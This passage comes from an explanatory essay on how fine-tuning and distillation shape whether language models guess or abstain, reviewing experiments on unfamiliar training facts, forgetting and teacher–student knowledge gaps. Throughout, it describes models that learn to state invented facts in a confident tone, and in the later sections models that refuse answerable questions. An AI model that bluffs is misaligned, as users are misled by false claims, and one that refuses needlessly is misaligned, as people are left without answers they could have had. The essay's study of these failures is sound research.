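The derivation also holds when the model is better informed than the demonstrator. Suppose the model could answer a set of chemistry questions with 95% accuracy, but the demonstrator wrote "I don't know" for 60% of them. A model that imitates the demonstrator as closely as possible will also abstain on 60%. If the demonstrator shares a common misconception and gives the same wrong answer to a third of the questions, the model learns to give that answer a third of the time, even though it could give the right one.

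These faults don't cancel out when both occur. A model trained by a film enthusiast who knows no chemistry could make up film titles and decline chemistry questions it could have answered, yet its overall rate of abstention might look reasonable. So a developer can't tell whether a model's caution is well placed just from how often it abstains. The developer has to compare abstention with accuracy for each question, or at least for each subject.

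### What the prompt leaves out

A demonstrator may also rely on something in the surroundings instead of a fact from memory, as the help desk technician did with the second screen. Unlike a missing fact, this kind of missing context is often something the person asking can supply. The best reply is then to ask for it, which the technician never needed to do, rather than to guess or abstain.

The algebra confirms that putting all the missing information into the prompt, a remedy Gao thought impractical, would work. Once $x$ includes $h$, only one value of $h$ is left in the sum, and the best copy answers exactly as the demonstrator would. If the prompt supplies only enough information to cut the plausible answers from 20 to 2, accuracy rises from 4.5% to 45%, as the table shows, but the copy is still wrong 45% of the time and no more likely to express uncertainty.

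Another possibility is to take information away from the demonstrator. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play two maze games while seeing only the area immediately around them, and guide a robot arm to insert pegs without seeing the shape of the hole, so they had to explore. Policies that copied them did better on new mazes and pegs than policies that copied people with a full view. The paper also proves an upper bound on the copy's shortfall, one term of which grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the amount of task information the demonstrator has and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated.

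The policies trained on the full images in both conditions, so the result concerns how well behavior transfers to new tasks, not hidden information. It still suggests that the help desk's developer could switch off the technician's second screen. The technician would then have to ask which printer the customer owns, and the model could learn to ask the same question. The method can't do much about facts in a demonstrator's memory, because people can't forget what they know on request.

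### Mental arithmetic

Gao's calculator example is harder to fit into the derivation because the question determines the product of 17 and 24, leaving nothing hidden. $P(h \mid x)$ is 1 for 408 and 0 for every other number, so the best possible imitator always writes 408 without guessing.

A real model may not be able to compute that copy. If it can only narrow the product down to ten or so candidates, it is in a similar position to a model that lacks a fact. Because the demonstrator wrote the answer directly, the closest this model can get is to pick a candidate and write it the same way.

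A model can supply missing computation itself, unlike missing information. A larger model, or one that writes out its working, may reach the answer. The demonstrator can help by writing out the steps, which turns one hard prediction into several easy ones. This only works if the steps are small enough for the model and don't depend on having seen the result.

An experiment in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating this case. The demonstrator and the learner were the same model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, so they had the same stored facts and ability. The only difference was that the demonstrator could see a correct solution.

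They first compared the model's answers with and without the solution on 100 mathematics problems that it sometimes got right. When the model could see the full solution, its score rose from 0.30 to 0.98, and its average answer shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873. Its use of ten words that often mark doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8. Shorter answers explain only part of this drop, because the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell, from about 14 to about 5.

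They then fine-tuned the original model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other, and tested it without any solutions. The scores are percentages on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

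All the training answers were correct, but copying the informed ones made the model much worse. Kim and colleagues explain that the informed answers assume information the model won't have when it works alone.

Scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are noisy. Robert and Qader (2026) note in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that each edition has only 30 questions and that two random seeds can give scores up to 15 points apart. But a fall of more than 34 points is well outside that range, and the score on the much larger MATH500 also fell by about 27 points. The cause is in more serious doubt. The informed answers were about a sixth as long as the others, so the model may have failed because it learned to do less working rather than to sound sure, and this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. It also measures accuracy, not whether the model's final answers admitted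 any doubt.

A better-informed teacher isn't always harmful. Feng and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt math problems and trained it to match a copy of itself that had the reference solution. Its average score over three competitions rose from 38.6% to 42.8%. It reached 48.4% with their own method, which also gives the teacher the student's complete attempt and trains the teacher to stay close to what the student would write. In the derivation's terms, the average of an informed teacher's behavior can still be better than what the student already does. The danger comes from the part of that behavior that makes sense only to someone who has seen the answer.

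### Treating its own words as evidence

Hidden information can also lead to a fault that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion, in which the model generates a statement and then treats it as information from someone who knew. They open with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that it's tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again.

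The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and what was inside. When the model has to choose, it gives each box a probability of one half, as the derivation predicts. Suppose it picks box 1. In the records, the expert found the prize every time they opened box 1, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty, even though the correct probability is still one half.

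The model errs by treating its own choice as the expert's. Ortega and colleagues would treat that choice as an intervention, which in causal inference means an action imposed from outside, so it is no evidence of where the prize was. They tried both treatments on a five-armed bandit, a choice among five levers that pay out at different rates. The model that treated its own pulls as evidence settled mostly on a wrong lever in two of three runs. In one of these, it pulled lever 3 in the last 18 of 20 rounds, though lever 1 was the best. The model that treated its pulls as interventions was mainly pulling lever 1 by the end of all three runs.

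Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied the same kind of problem over 2,000 rounds. At some noise settings, behavior cloning picked a lever at random and kept repeating it, so it was right in only about a fifth of cases. Methods that train on the learner's own actions recovered whenever the feedback contained any information about the right lever. But every method's first pull was random, because there was no feedback yet.

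A trivia question is like that first pull. The model learns nothing about where Benedict is between the question and the answer, so removing self-delusion wouldn't stop it from naming a state at random. It would change what the model writes next. A deluded model that has written "Texas" continues as a knowledgeable writer would after writing "Texas", perhaps with a confident sentence about the Texan climate. A model without the delusion would still be unsure where Benedict is, so if it kept copying the expert, it would guess again and might put the town in Washington a sentence later. It would contradict itself more often but be no more likely to admit that it didn't know.

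The two faults also need different tests. A one-word answer leaves almost no room for self-delusion, so short trivia questions like those of Gekhman and colleagues mainly measure the initial guess. A long answer, such as a biography, can contain both faults, because the model can invent a date and then write a paragraph of invented consequences. Teaching the model to abstain at the outset would prevent both in that case, because it would have no invented date to build on.

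## Whether fine-tuned models carry the guessing habit to new questions

The best possible copy of a better-informed demonstrator guesses on new questions, but a real network might never become that copy. One reader of Goldberg's essay expected that it wouldn't if training adjusted the whole network, because the model would store the title of Han Solo's film and would not need to learn to bluff. The reader also wondered whether LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, would do better on facts than full training.

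This objection is right that fine-tuning can store new facts, though it does so slowly. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on questions it had never answered correctly, and after 50 passes over the data it got all of them right. But the objection also assumes that the model doesn't pick up a guessing habit while storing these facts, which contradicts premise 3.

If the argument is right, a model fine-tuned to copy answers it didn't know will also make more unhedged false statements in reply to other questions it can't answer. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, so a test has to count abstentions separately from errors. It should also compare training sets that differ only in how they treat unfamiliar questions.

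### What the unfamiliar examples teach

Kang and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to this. They reason that a model which can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. They call the best response of this kind a "blind guess". For SFT it is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\; -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \log P(y_i)$$

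where $y_i$ is the demonstrator's answer to the $i$-th unfamiliar question, and $P$ is a single set of probabilities that the model uses for all of them. The solution is just how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Familiar examples don't appear in the sum, so they have no influence on the blind guess. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model falls back on this guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

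The test used Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called MMLU. Half the training questions were familiar and half were unfamiliar. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly across all four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C.

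Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly distributed answers drifted towards 25% for each letter. The other drifted towards 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the right answer was A or D. It had learned what to answer when it didn't know, since no fact about history or chemistry could explain that split.

In a similar experiment with short trivia questions, the model could say "I don't know". Here a question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts.

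| Answers in the training data | What happened as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| Just as many "I don't know" answers, but placed at random | No change in how readily the model said "I don't know" |

The random placement matters most for the argument. The model in the last row had seen "I don't know" as often as the model in the row above, and both started with whatever internal signal of ignorance the pretrained Llama 2 has. But only the training data for the row above linked "I don't know" to that signal. The derivation predicted this result for a demonstrator whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training data makes a model cautious in the right places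 only if they are given for questions that model can't answer.

The habit also appeared in longer answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model to write short biographies and plot summaries, using the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles as the demonstrations. For obscure subjects, its answers had about as much detail as for famous ones, but more of the detail was false. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, the model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. On average, fewer than half of the statements it made were true. (The researchers found that reinforcement learning and reward models also produce a default for unfamiliar inputs, which depends on the rewards.)

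These experiments are good evidence that a model learns how to treat unfamiliar questions from the unfamiliar examples in its training data, since Kang and colleagues changed only those examples. They don't show that fine-tuning made the model guess more than before. The pretrained model also guessed when prompted with a few worked examples, and the researchers counted its wrong guesses to measure how unfamiliar a question was. The researchers used LoRA for all the training, so someone who believes that full fine-tuning behaves differently could discount these results.

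### What happens as the model stores new facts

Gekhman and colleagues let their model train long enough to learn the unfamiliar facts. Each training set had 6,142 questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, spouses and record labels, and they varied the share of questions whose answers the model didn't know from none to all. No person, place or other name in the training questions or answers appeared in the test set.

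The model reached its best accuracy on held-out questions after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones lowered its accuracy in proportion to their share of the data.

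A simple regression describes the relationship, with accuracy in percent:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy fell much more for a model trained only on unknown questions. It answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at its best point in training, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

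This result goes against the objection under Goldberg's essay. If storing the fact made the example harmless, the harm should have shrunk as the model learned the facts, but it grew. The result also fits poorly with Goldberg's own account, in which memorizing an unfamiliar pair wastes some effort but does no damage.

Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern, at less than half the strength, on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data. Training the model on the locations of obscure places made it worse at naming the founders of companies. They take this as evidence that the model had learned to answer without grounds. This reading is reasonable, but if training had damaged the stored facts themselves, the damage could have spread in the same way.

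Their side experiment with "I don't know" is more direct. They took a training set that was half unknown and replaced the answers to the unknown half with that phrase. They report how many test questions the model then answered and how accurate those answers were. Multiplying the two gives the share of all test questions in each group:

| Training answers for unknown questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
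|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, at the best point | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| True answers, after 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know", at the best point | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know", after 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

About a third of the test questions were unknown to the pretrained model. The model trained on true answers answered all of them, nearly always wrongly. Training on the replaced answers turned more than half of all the errors into abstentions, but lowered the share of right answers by 5 to 7 points. It also kept longer training from reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered.

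It is less clear that the *unknown* examples caused the guessing. A model trained only on known facts would have seen 6,142 questions, all of them answered. "Always answer" fits that data as well as "answer if you know". Gekhman and colleagues don't report how often such a model abstains, but nothing in that data would obviously teach it to. Removing unknown facts from the training data can therefore protect the model's existing knowledge without teaching it to abstain when it lacks an answer. The researchers mention a related drawback, that the discarded examples could have taught the model to express uncertainty.

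### How far the effect spreads

Goldberg's account left open how many unfamiliar examples it takes to cause harm, and whether a model might guess only on questions that resemble them. Dang, Hu and colleagues studied both in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), training all the model's weights, as the objection requires.

They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on some of these facts, so they knew which ones it had seen. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, using people missing from the pretraining data for one attribute at a time. After three passes through the fine-tuning data, the model's accuracy on that attribute had fallen by more than half for people who were in the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning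 data. Its accuracy also fell on the other three attributes, and fell somewhat more on real-world questions like those Gekhman and colleagues used.

The number of unfamiliar examples mattered less than whether any familiar ones of the same kind remained in the training data. For example, when the researchers kept the rest of the known majors, accuracy fell slowly until the unknown ones were in the large majority, but when they removed the known majors, even a small number of unknown ones reduced it sharply.

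Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it produces the next one. As the share of unfamiliar people rose, the model gave less weight to the person's name when answering and made more errors. This makes sense if an unfamiliar name doesn't help predict the answer. The model can learn to produce a plausible major from the rest of the question, and it then does the same for familiar people.

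Dang and colleagues largely reversed this by adding a small number of known facts near the end of training. The added facts weren't the ones in the test, so the model can't have just relearned the answers. At least some of the tested facts must have remained in the weights while the model answered wrongly about them. That looks more like a bad habit than forgetting, although a habit of ignoring the name is slightly different from a habit of asserting things.

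The effect spread mainly between tasks with overlapping wording, and similarity of meaning mattered less. So a model guesses more on questions that resemble the unfamiliar ones it was fine-tuned on, even if the resemblance is only in wording.

### Guessing and forgetting

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* presents the strongest challenge to the guessing habit as an explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiment on three openly available models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 well-known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts reached 93% in the first pass or two, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When trained without the unknown facts, it finished at 96%.

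The researchers consider three possible causes of this loss. The model may have learned to answer regardless of what it knows, an explanation they attribute to Schulman among others. It may have run out of capacity, so that new facts replaced old ones. Or the new facts may have interfered with stored facts that the model represents in a similar way.

To separate these, they invented places and assigned each to a country. Some had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same question and the same choice of countries, and the model learned all the new facts in both. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points from its peak with a million spliced names, but by 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

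The researchers count this against a purely behavioral explanation because both training sets teach the same behavior. Each example asks about an unknown place, and the demonstrator names a country without hesitation. If a habit of answering without grounds made the model get Milan wrong, training on names like "Loc_fcfb46ee" should do as much damage as training on names like "Bergadena". The result also counts against limited capacity as an explanation, since the model learned a million new facts with almost no damage.

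They then made partly random names, with 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity here is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the invented and real places before fine-tuning, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| Invented place names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
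| Spliced names with two random tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Spliced names with one random token | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Spliced names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Replacing the real countries the model learned as answers with invented ones or random labels barely changed the loss, which stayed at 38 to 41 points for a million spliced names and about 4 points for a million identifiers.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory. It represents each place $x$ by a vector $k_x$ and each possible answer $y$ by a vector $u_y$. One training step on a new place $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old place $x_h$ by

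$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j}-\bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j},\; k_{x_h}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, angle brackets denote the inner product, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for the new place. The last factor measures how similarly the model represents the two places. Training the model to place Bergadena in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, while training it to place a dissimilar identifier there has little effect on Milan.

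The formula fits the order of the rows in the table, but it gets a comparison wrong when the number of facts changes too. In the full theory, forgetting rises with the number of new facts times their mean squared similarity to the old fact. Using the similarities in the table, that product is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for ten thousand spliced names. The theory therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused less. The researchers present their theory as qualitative, and the similarity in the table may not be the one that governs recall. The experimental contrast between names and identifiers doesn't depend on the formula.

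That contrast doesn't test what the argument about imitation predicts. Kaplan and colleagues adopt Gekhman and colleagues' definition of a hallucination, so they measure lost knowledge, while premise 3 is about questions whose answers the model never had. A model that already answers the question about Milan correctly would still do so if it became more willing to answer, and Kang and colleagues' models kept answering familiar questions well while they guessed on unfamiliar ones. The guessing habit therefore probably isn't the main reason that fine-tuned models lose facts, which weakens the behavioral reading that Gekhman and colleagues gave their earlier results. The result doesn't show whether the model trained on random identifiers would guess about a real village it had never encountered.

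The experiment also doesn't exclude a narrower version of the behavioral explanation. Dang and colleagues found that bad answering habits spread through similar wording. A model trained on random identifiers might therefore learn to guess only about things that look like random identifiers, which the names of real cities don't. A habit that spreads this way is hard to distinguish from interference by measuring accuracy alone.

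Another of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments comes close to the situation Schulman described, in which fine-tuning changes how the model retrieves its stored facts but not the facts themselves. They used the same mixture of facts but trained only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and not its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The model learned the format of the task, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, but it learned almost none of the new facts, answering only 1.0% of the unknown ones correctly. Its accuracy on the other well-known facts stayed at 93.1%.

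By the paper's definition, this model hardly hallucinates, but it still got 99% of the 8,000 unknown questions wrong after training on their answers. The researchers didn't count abstentions, but no training answer said "I don't know", so the model almost certainly replied with wrong names. A developer worried about forgetting would be pleased with this model, but its apparent guessing is the outcome that Schulman warned of.

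Facts and format separated less cleanly in the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training all the attention layers still caused forgetting, and to prevent it the researchers had to train only one type of matrix within those layers. LoRA, which the reader who commented on Goldberg's essay had hopes for, made only a small difference in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With LoRA, the model learned about 95% of the unknown facts and finished at 81% to 83% on the well-known ones, compared with 78% for full training.

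Ordinary fine-tuning data does less damage than these deliberately difficult mixtures. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the model's accuracy on known facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, then fell to 79.5% after five passes. The final score was about six questions out of 229 below the starting score.

They also prevented most of the forgetting with self-distillation, which saves a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts and then, during later training, penalizes changes that move the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. The model still learned 93% of the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. But the copy has learned only from questions with answers, so staying close to it doesn't teach the model to abstain and may do nothing to reduce guessing.

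### Abstention before and after fine-tuning

The direct way to measure the guessing habit is to compare how often a model abstains before and after SFT. The rate before SFT is hard to pin down because a pretrained model continues text, so whether it abstains depends on the prompt. If the prompt is a list of questions with confident answers, the model will probably produce another confident answer.

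*AbstentionBench* (2025) made the comparison on questions that a model should decline to answer, using one series of models from the pretrained Llama 3.1 through the stages of Tülu, a published post-training recipe. On most kinds of question, the models got better at abstaining during SFT. They tended to improve further in the next stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers. Taken alone, this contradicts the idea that SFT always teaches a model to guess.

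Becker and colleagues tested a model after standard SFT on several types of questions, including some with false premises or invented concepts. Depending on the type, it refused between 44% and 57% of the questions that had no answer, so it had not learned from SFT to answer everything. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding if the training data includes refusals, which developers often put there. Becker and colleagues found both justified and needless refusals in their training data.

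SFT can also teach models to abstain too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tests prompts that offer "Unknown" as a possible answer. Models chose it for 34.5% of answerable questions, and more often for unanswerable ones. The paper attributes most of this excess caution to instruction tuning, arguing that models learn a broad rule that "Unknown" is often acceptable when the reasoning gets difficult. The probability of "Unknown" rose most in a checkpoint that had undergone SFT, and hardly at all in a model trained by reinforcement learning without SFT.

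These results make Goldberg's claim that supervised training teaches a model to "lie" look too narrow. On new questions, a fine-tuned model copies how its demonstrations handle hard or unfamiliar ones. It learns to guess if the demonstrators answer those questions without hedging because they know more than it does, but it can also learn to refuse, even when it could have answered, if the data contains many refusals.

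*AbstentionBench* found that SFT made the model sharply worse at abstaining on one kind of question, those that leave out information needed for the answer. Gao's example of the model that should have asked before acting fits this description, as does the help desk customer who never mentions which printer they own. The benchmark doesn't establish that the demonstrators had private information about those questions, so the match with Gao's argument is only suggestive. *AbstentionBench* proposes adding more of these incomplete prompts to the SFT data, which would give the model examples of noticing that something is missing.

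## When the demonstrator is another language model

Having people write answers is slow and expensive, so developers often have a stronger language model write them. In this training, called distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted that a small network trained on ChatGPT's output, as Alpaca was, would hallucinate more often because it stores fewer facts than ChatGPT.

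Goldberg expected open models trained on GPT's answers to learn to hallucinate, and also to abstain needlessly. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning partly to make its models decline questions they couldn't answer, and an open model imitating them may copy those refusals even when it knows the answer.

The effect of a training question therefore depends on both models:

| | Student knows the answer | Student doesn't know the answer |
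|---|---|---|
| **Teacher knows and answers** | Student learns to state what it knows | Student learns to guess |
| **Teacher doesn't know and abstains** | Student learns to abstain needlessly | Student learns to abstain when it should |

If a small student knows little that its teacher doesn't, needless abstention will be rare and guessing will be the main problem. Two models of similar size trained on different text would produce more of both. The table also assumes that the teacher abstains whenever it doesn't know the answer. Real teachers often guess, and then the student copies false answers, sometimes in place of correct ones it already knew.

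### Early students of ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers. Their main training set contained about 50,000 dialogues that users had shared online and about 37,000 answers from other public sources. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal or better.

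However, this training lowered the models' accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. LLaMA 13B fell from 20% to 15%, and the 7B model from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Meanwhile, the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's share. The models learned ChatGPT's confident tone but not its knowledge, as the argument about imitation predicts.

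But this experiment measured accuracy, not hallucination, so the lower scores don't show that the students made more things up. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmark. They cite an argument by Schulman, Gao and Goldberg when they suggest that developers may want to avoid imitating better models, but they didn't test it.

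One of their results seems to count against the argument. When they trained the students on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, accuracy on Natural Questions rose to 22% for the 7B model and 27% for the 13B model. Copying a better-informed teacher helped here, although a model can also gain accuracy by guessing more often instead of abstaining, since some guesses will be right.

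Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, ran a more direct test, which counted abstentions. They put trivia questions to LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B and made a training set from each model's results. If the model had answered a question correctly, they used the correct answer as the label, and otherwise they used "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model on one set or the other and tested it on 17,524 new questions. These are the averages over their five training lengths, from one to five passes through the data:

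| Source of the training labels | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 40.2% | 4.0% | 55.8% |
| The 13B model | 44.7% | 8.5% | 46.8% |

The larger model's labels roughly doubled the student's wrong answers. Even the lowest count with the 13B labels was above the highest count with the 7B labels. But the student also answered about 1,570 more questions on average and got half of those additional questions right, so whether it got worse depends on how much a wrong answer counts against it.

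Wee and Baghdadi think the extra errors confirm that a mismatch in knowledge causes hallucination. But because the 13B model knew more, the training set made from its answers contained fewer examples of "I don't know", which could make a student more likely to answer whether or not it knows. Separating the two explanations would require training sets with equal numbers of "I don't know" answers, like those Kang and colleagues used when they placed such answers at random.

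### Students that copy a teacher's reasoning

Much distillation since 2025 has trained students on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. DeepSeek, for example, released small models that it had fine-tuned on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The written reasoning shows the student more of the teacher's steps, but it supplies the facts stored in the teacher's parameters only where the teacher writes them down, so the student still lacks the rest when a new question depends on them.

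Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared these students with the models they started from, using two sets of factual questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Starting model | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
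| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

The smallest student lost the most, which would make sense if it had the largest knowledge gap to cover by bluffing, or if small models forget more during fine-tuning. Some points were lost without the model making a false statement. In one distilled Qwen model, 17.9% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA involved repeating the same flawed reasoning, which can use up the available length before the model answers.

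Yao and colleagues also tested calibration by asking each question ten times and comparing the consistency of the model's answers with their accuracy. For the 14B student, the average gap between the two rose only from 0.112 to 0.127, where 0 is perfect calibration.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that, on three benchmarks, R1's students hallucinated more than ordinary chat versions of the same models. But it also found that R1 itself hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3, even though R1 wasn't copying a better-informed teacher in the way its students were. Long reasoning may therefore add errors regardless of who wrote the examples.

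Abstention figures are harder to find for distilled models. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested reasoning and non-reasoning models on questions about obscure facts. Six models from DeepSeek, Microsoft and Google each left between 0% and 2.6% of the questions unanswered. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 70% wrongly and abstained on 2.6%. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 1.3%, so low abstention rates aren't confined to small student models.

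### Full probabilities instead of sampled text

A teacher's text shows which token the teacher chose but not how probable the alternatives were. If developers can see the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to match all of them, a method known as soft-label distillation. When the teacher is uncertain, the label might be 40% Texas and 35% Washington instead of just "Texas". Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* that soft labels should therefore discourage overconfidence.

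Soft labels convey the teacher's doubt, but the student needs to learn about its own. A teacher that is certain Benedict is in Hubbard County gives that answer nearly all the probability, so the soft label is almost the same as the written answer, and the student still can't see the knowledge behind it. Over many random samples of the teacher's text, words appear in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so training on those samples has the same target as training on soft labels, only with more noise.

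Nguyen and colleagues found small, mixed gains when they fine-tuned three students on a general set of instructions. For example, the share of Llama 2 7B's one-sentence news summaries that a checking model judged consistent with the article rose from 73.8% to 76.2%, while another measure of factuality on the same summaries fell from 91.2% to 89.7%. However, summaries are based on a supplied text, so the task involves little hidden information. The baseline was also trained on the data set's own answers rather than on text sampled from the teacher, so the gains may come simply from having a good teacher.

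*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that many of the best teachers are closed models, so developers often have only their text to copy. It finds that mixing text and probabilities works better than using either alone when both are available, though this result concerns general performance and not hallucination.

### When the student writes and the teacher scores

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each step of that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites Qwen3, Alibaba's family of models, as an example of this training.

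The teacher's facts are still hidden from the student, but the student now gets a response to its own guesses. If it writes "Texas" and the teacher considers Texas very unlikely, training makes "Texas" less likely. This can change what the best student does. A common version of the method minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the student's answers instead of the teacher's. In the notation used for human demonstrators, with $h$ now standing for the teacher's extra knowledge, the lowest loss comes from

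$$q(a \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_h P(h \mid x)\,\log P(a \mid x,h)\Big)$$

This is a geometric average of the teacher's probabilities, scaled so that the results add up to 1. Copying the teacher's text gives an ordinary average. The geometric average gives a much lower probability to an answer that the teacher usually gives almost no probability.

Suppose again that the student finds 20 places equally plausible. On each question, the teacher gives 98% to the right place, 1% to "I don't know", and 1% to the 19 wrong places combined. A student that copied the teacher's text perfectly would abstain 1% of the time. With the reverse divergence, the best student abstains 39% of the time, because the teacher gives "I don't know" about 19 times the probability of any particular wrong place. If the teacher gave "I don't know" only 0.01%, the student would abstain less than 1% of the time and guess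 otherwise.

So on-policy distillation could reduce guessing without closing the knowledge gap between teacher and student, but only if the teacher assigns some probability to answers like "I don't know". The calculation treats each answer as a single token and assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss, which may not happen in practice.

Experiments have studied expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning more than abstention. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" in the output of Qwen3-1.7B. Ordinary on-policy distillation barely changed their share of the tokens, from 1.080% to 1.074%. When the teacher was also given a reference solution, the share fell to 0.850%.

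### A teacher that has seen the solution

The teacher can also be a copy of the student that receives something extra, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. This extra context is then the only hidden information. (Kaplan and colleagues' remedy for forgetting is also called self-distillation, but their teacher saw nothing that the student didn't.)

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* shows how this removes doubt. In one example, the student was heading for a wrong answer when it wrote "But wait". The teacher that had seen the answer gave those words a much lower probability than a teacher that hadn't, so training discouraged the student from stopping to check when checking might have corrected its mistake.

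How much expressed doubt disappears depends on what the teacher is given. Kim and colleagues found that giving a model full solutions removed nearly all of its doubt words. When they gave it only the final write-up, without the long working, its score still rose from 0.30 to 0.78, but its doubt words fell only from 182.5 to 159.8 per answer.

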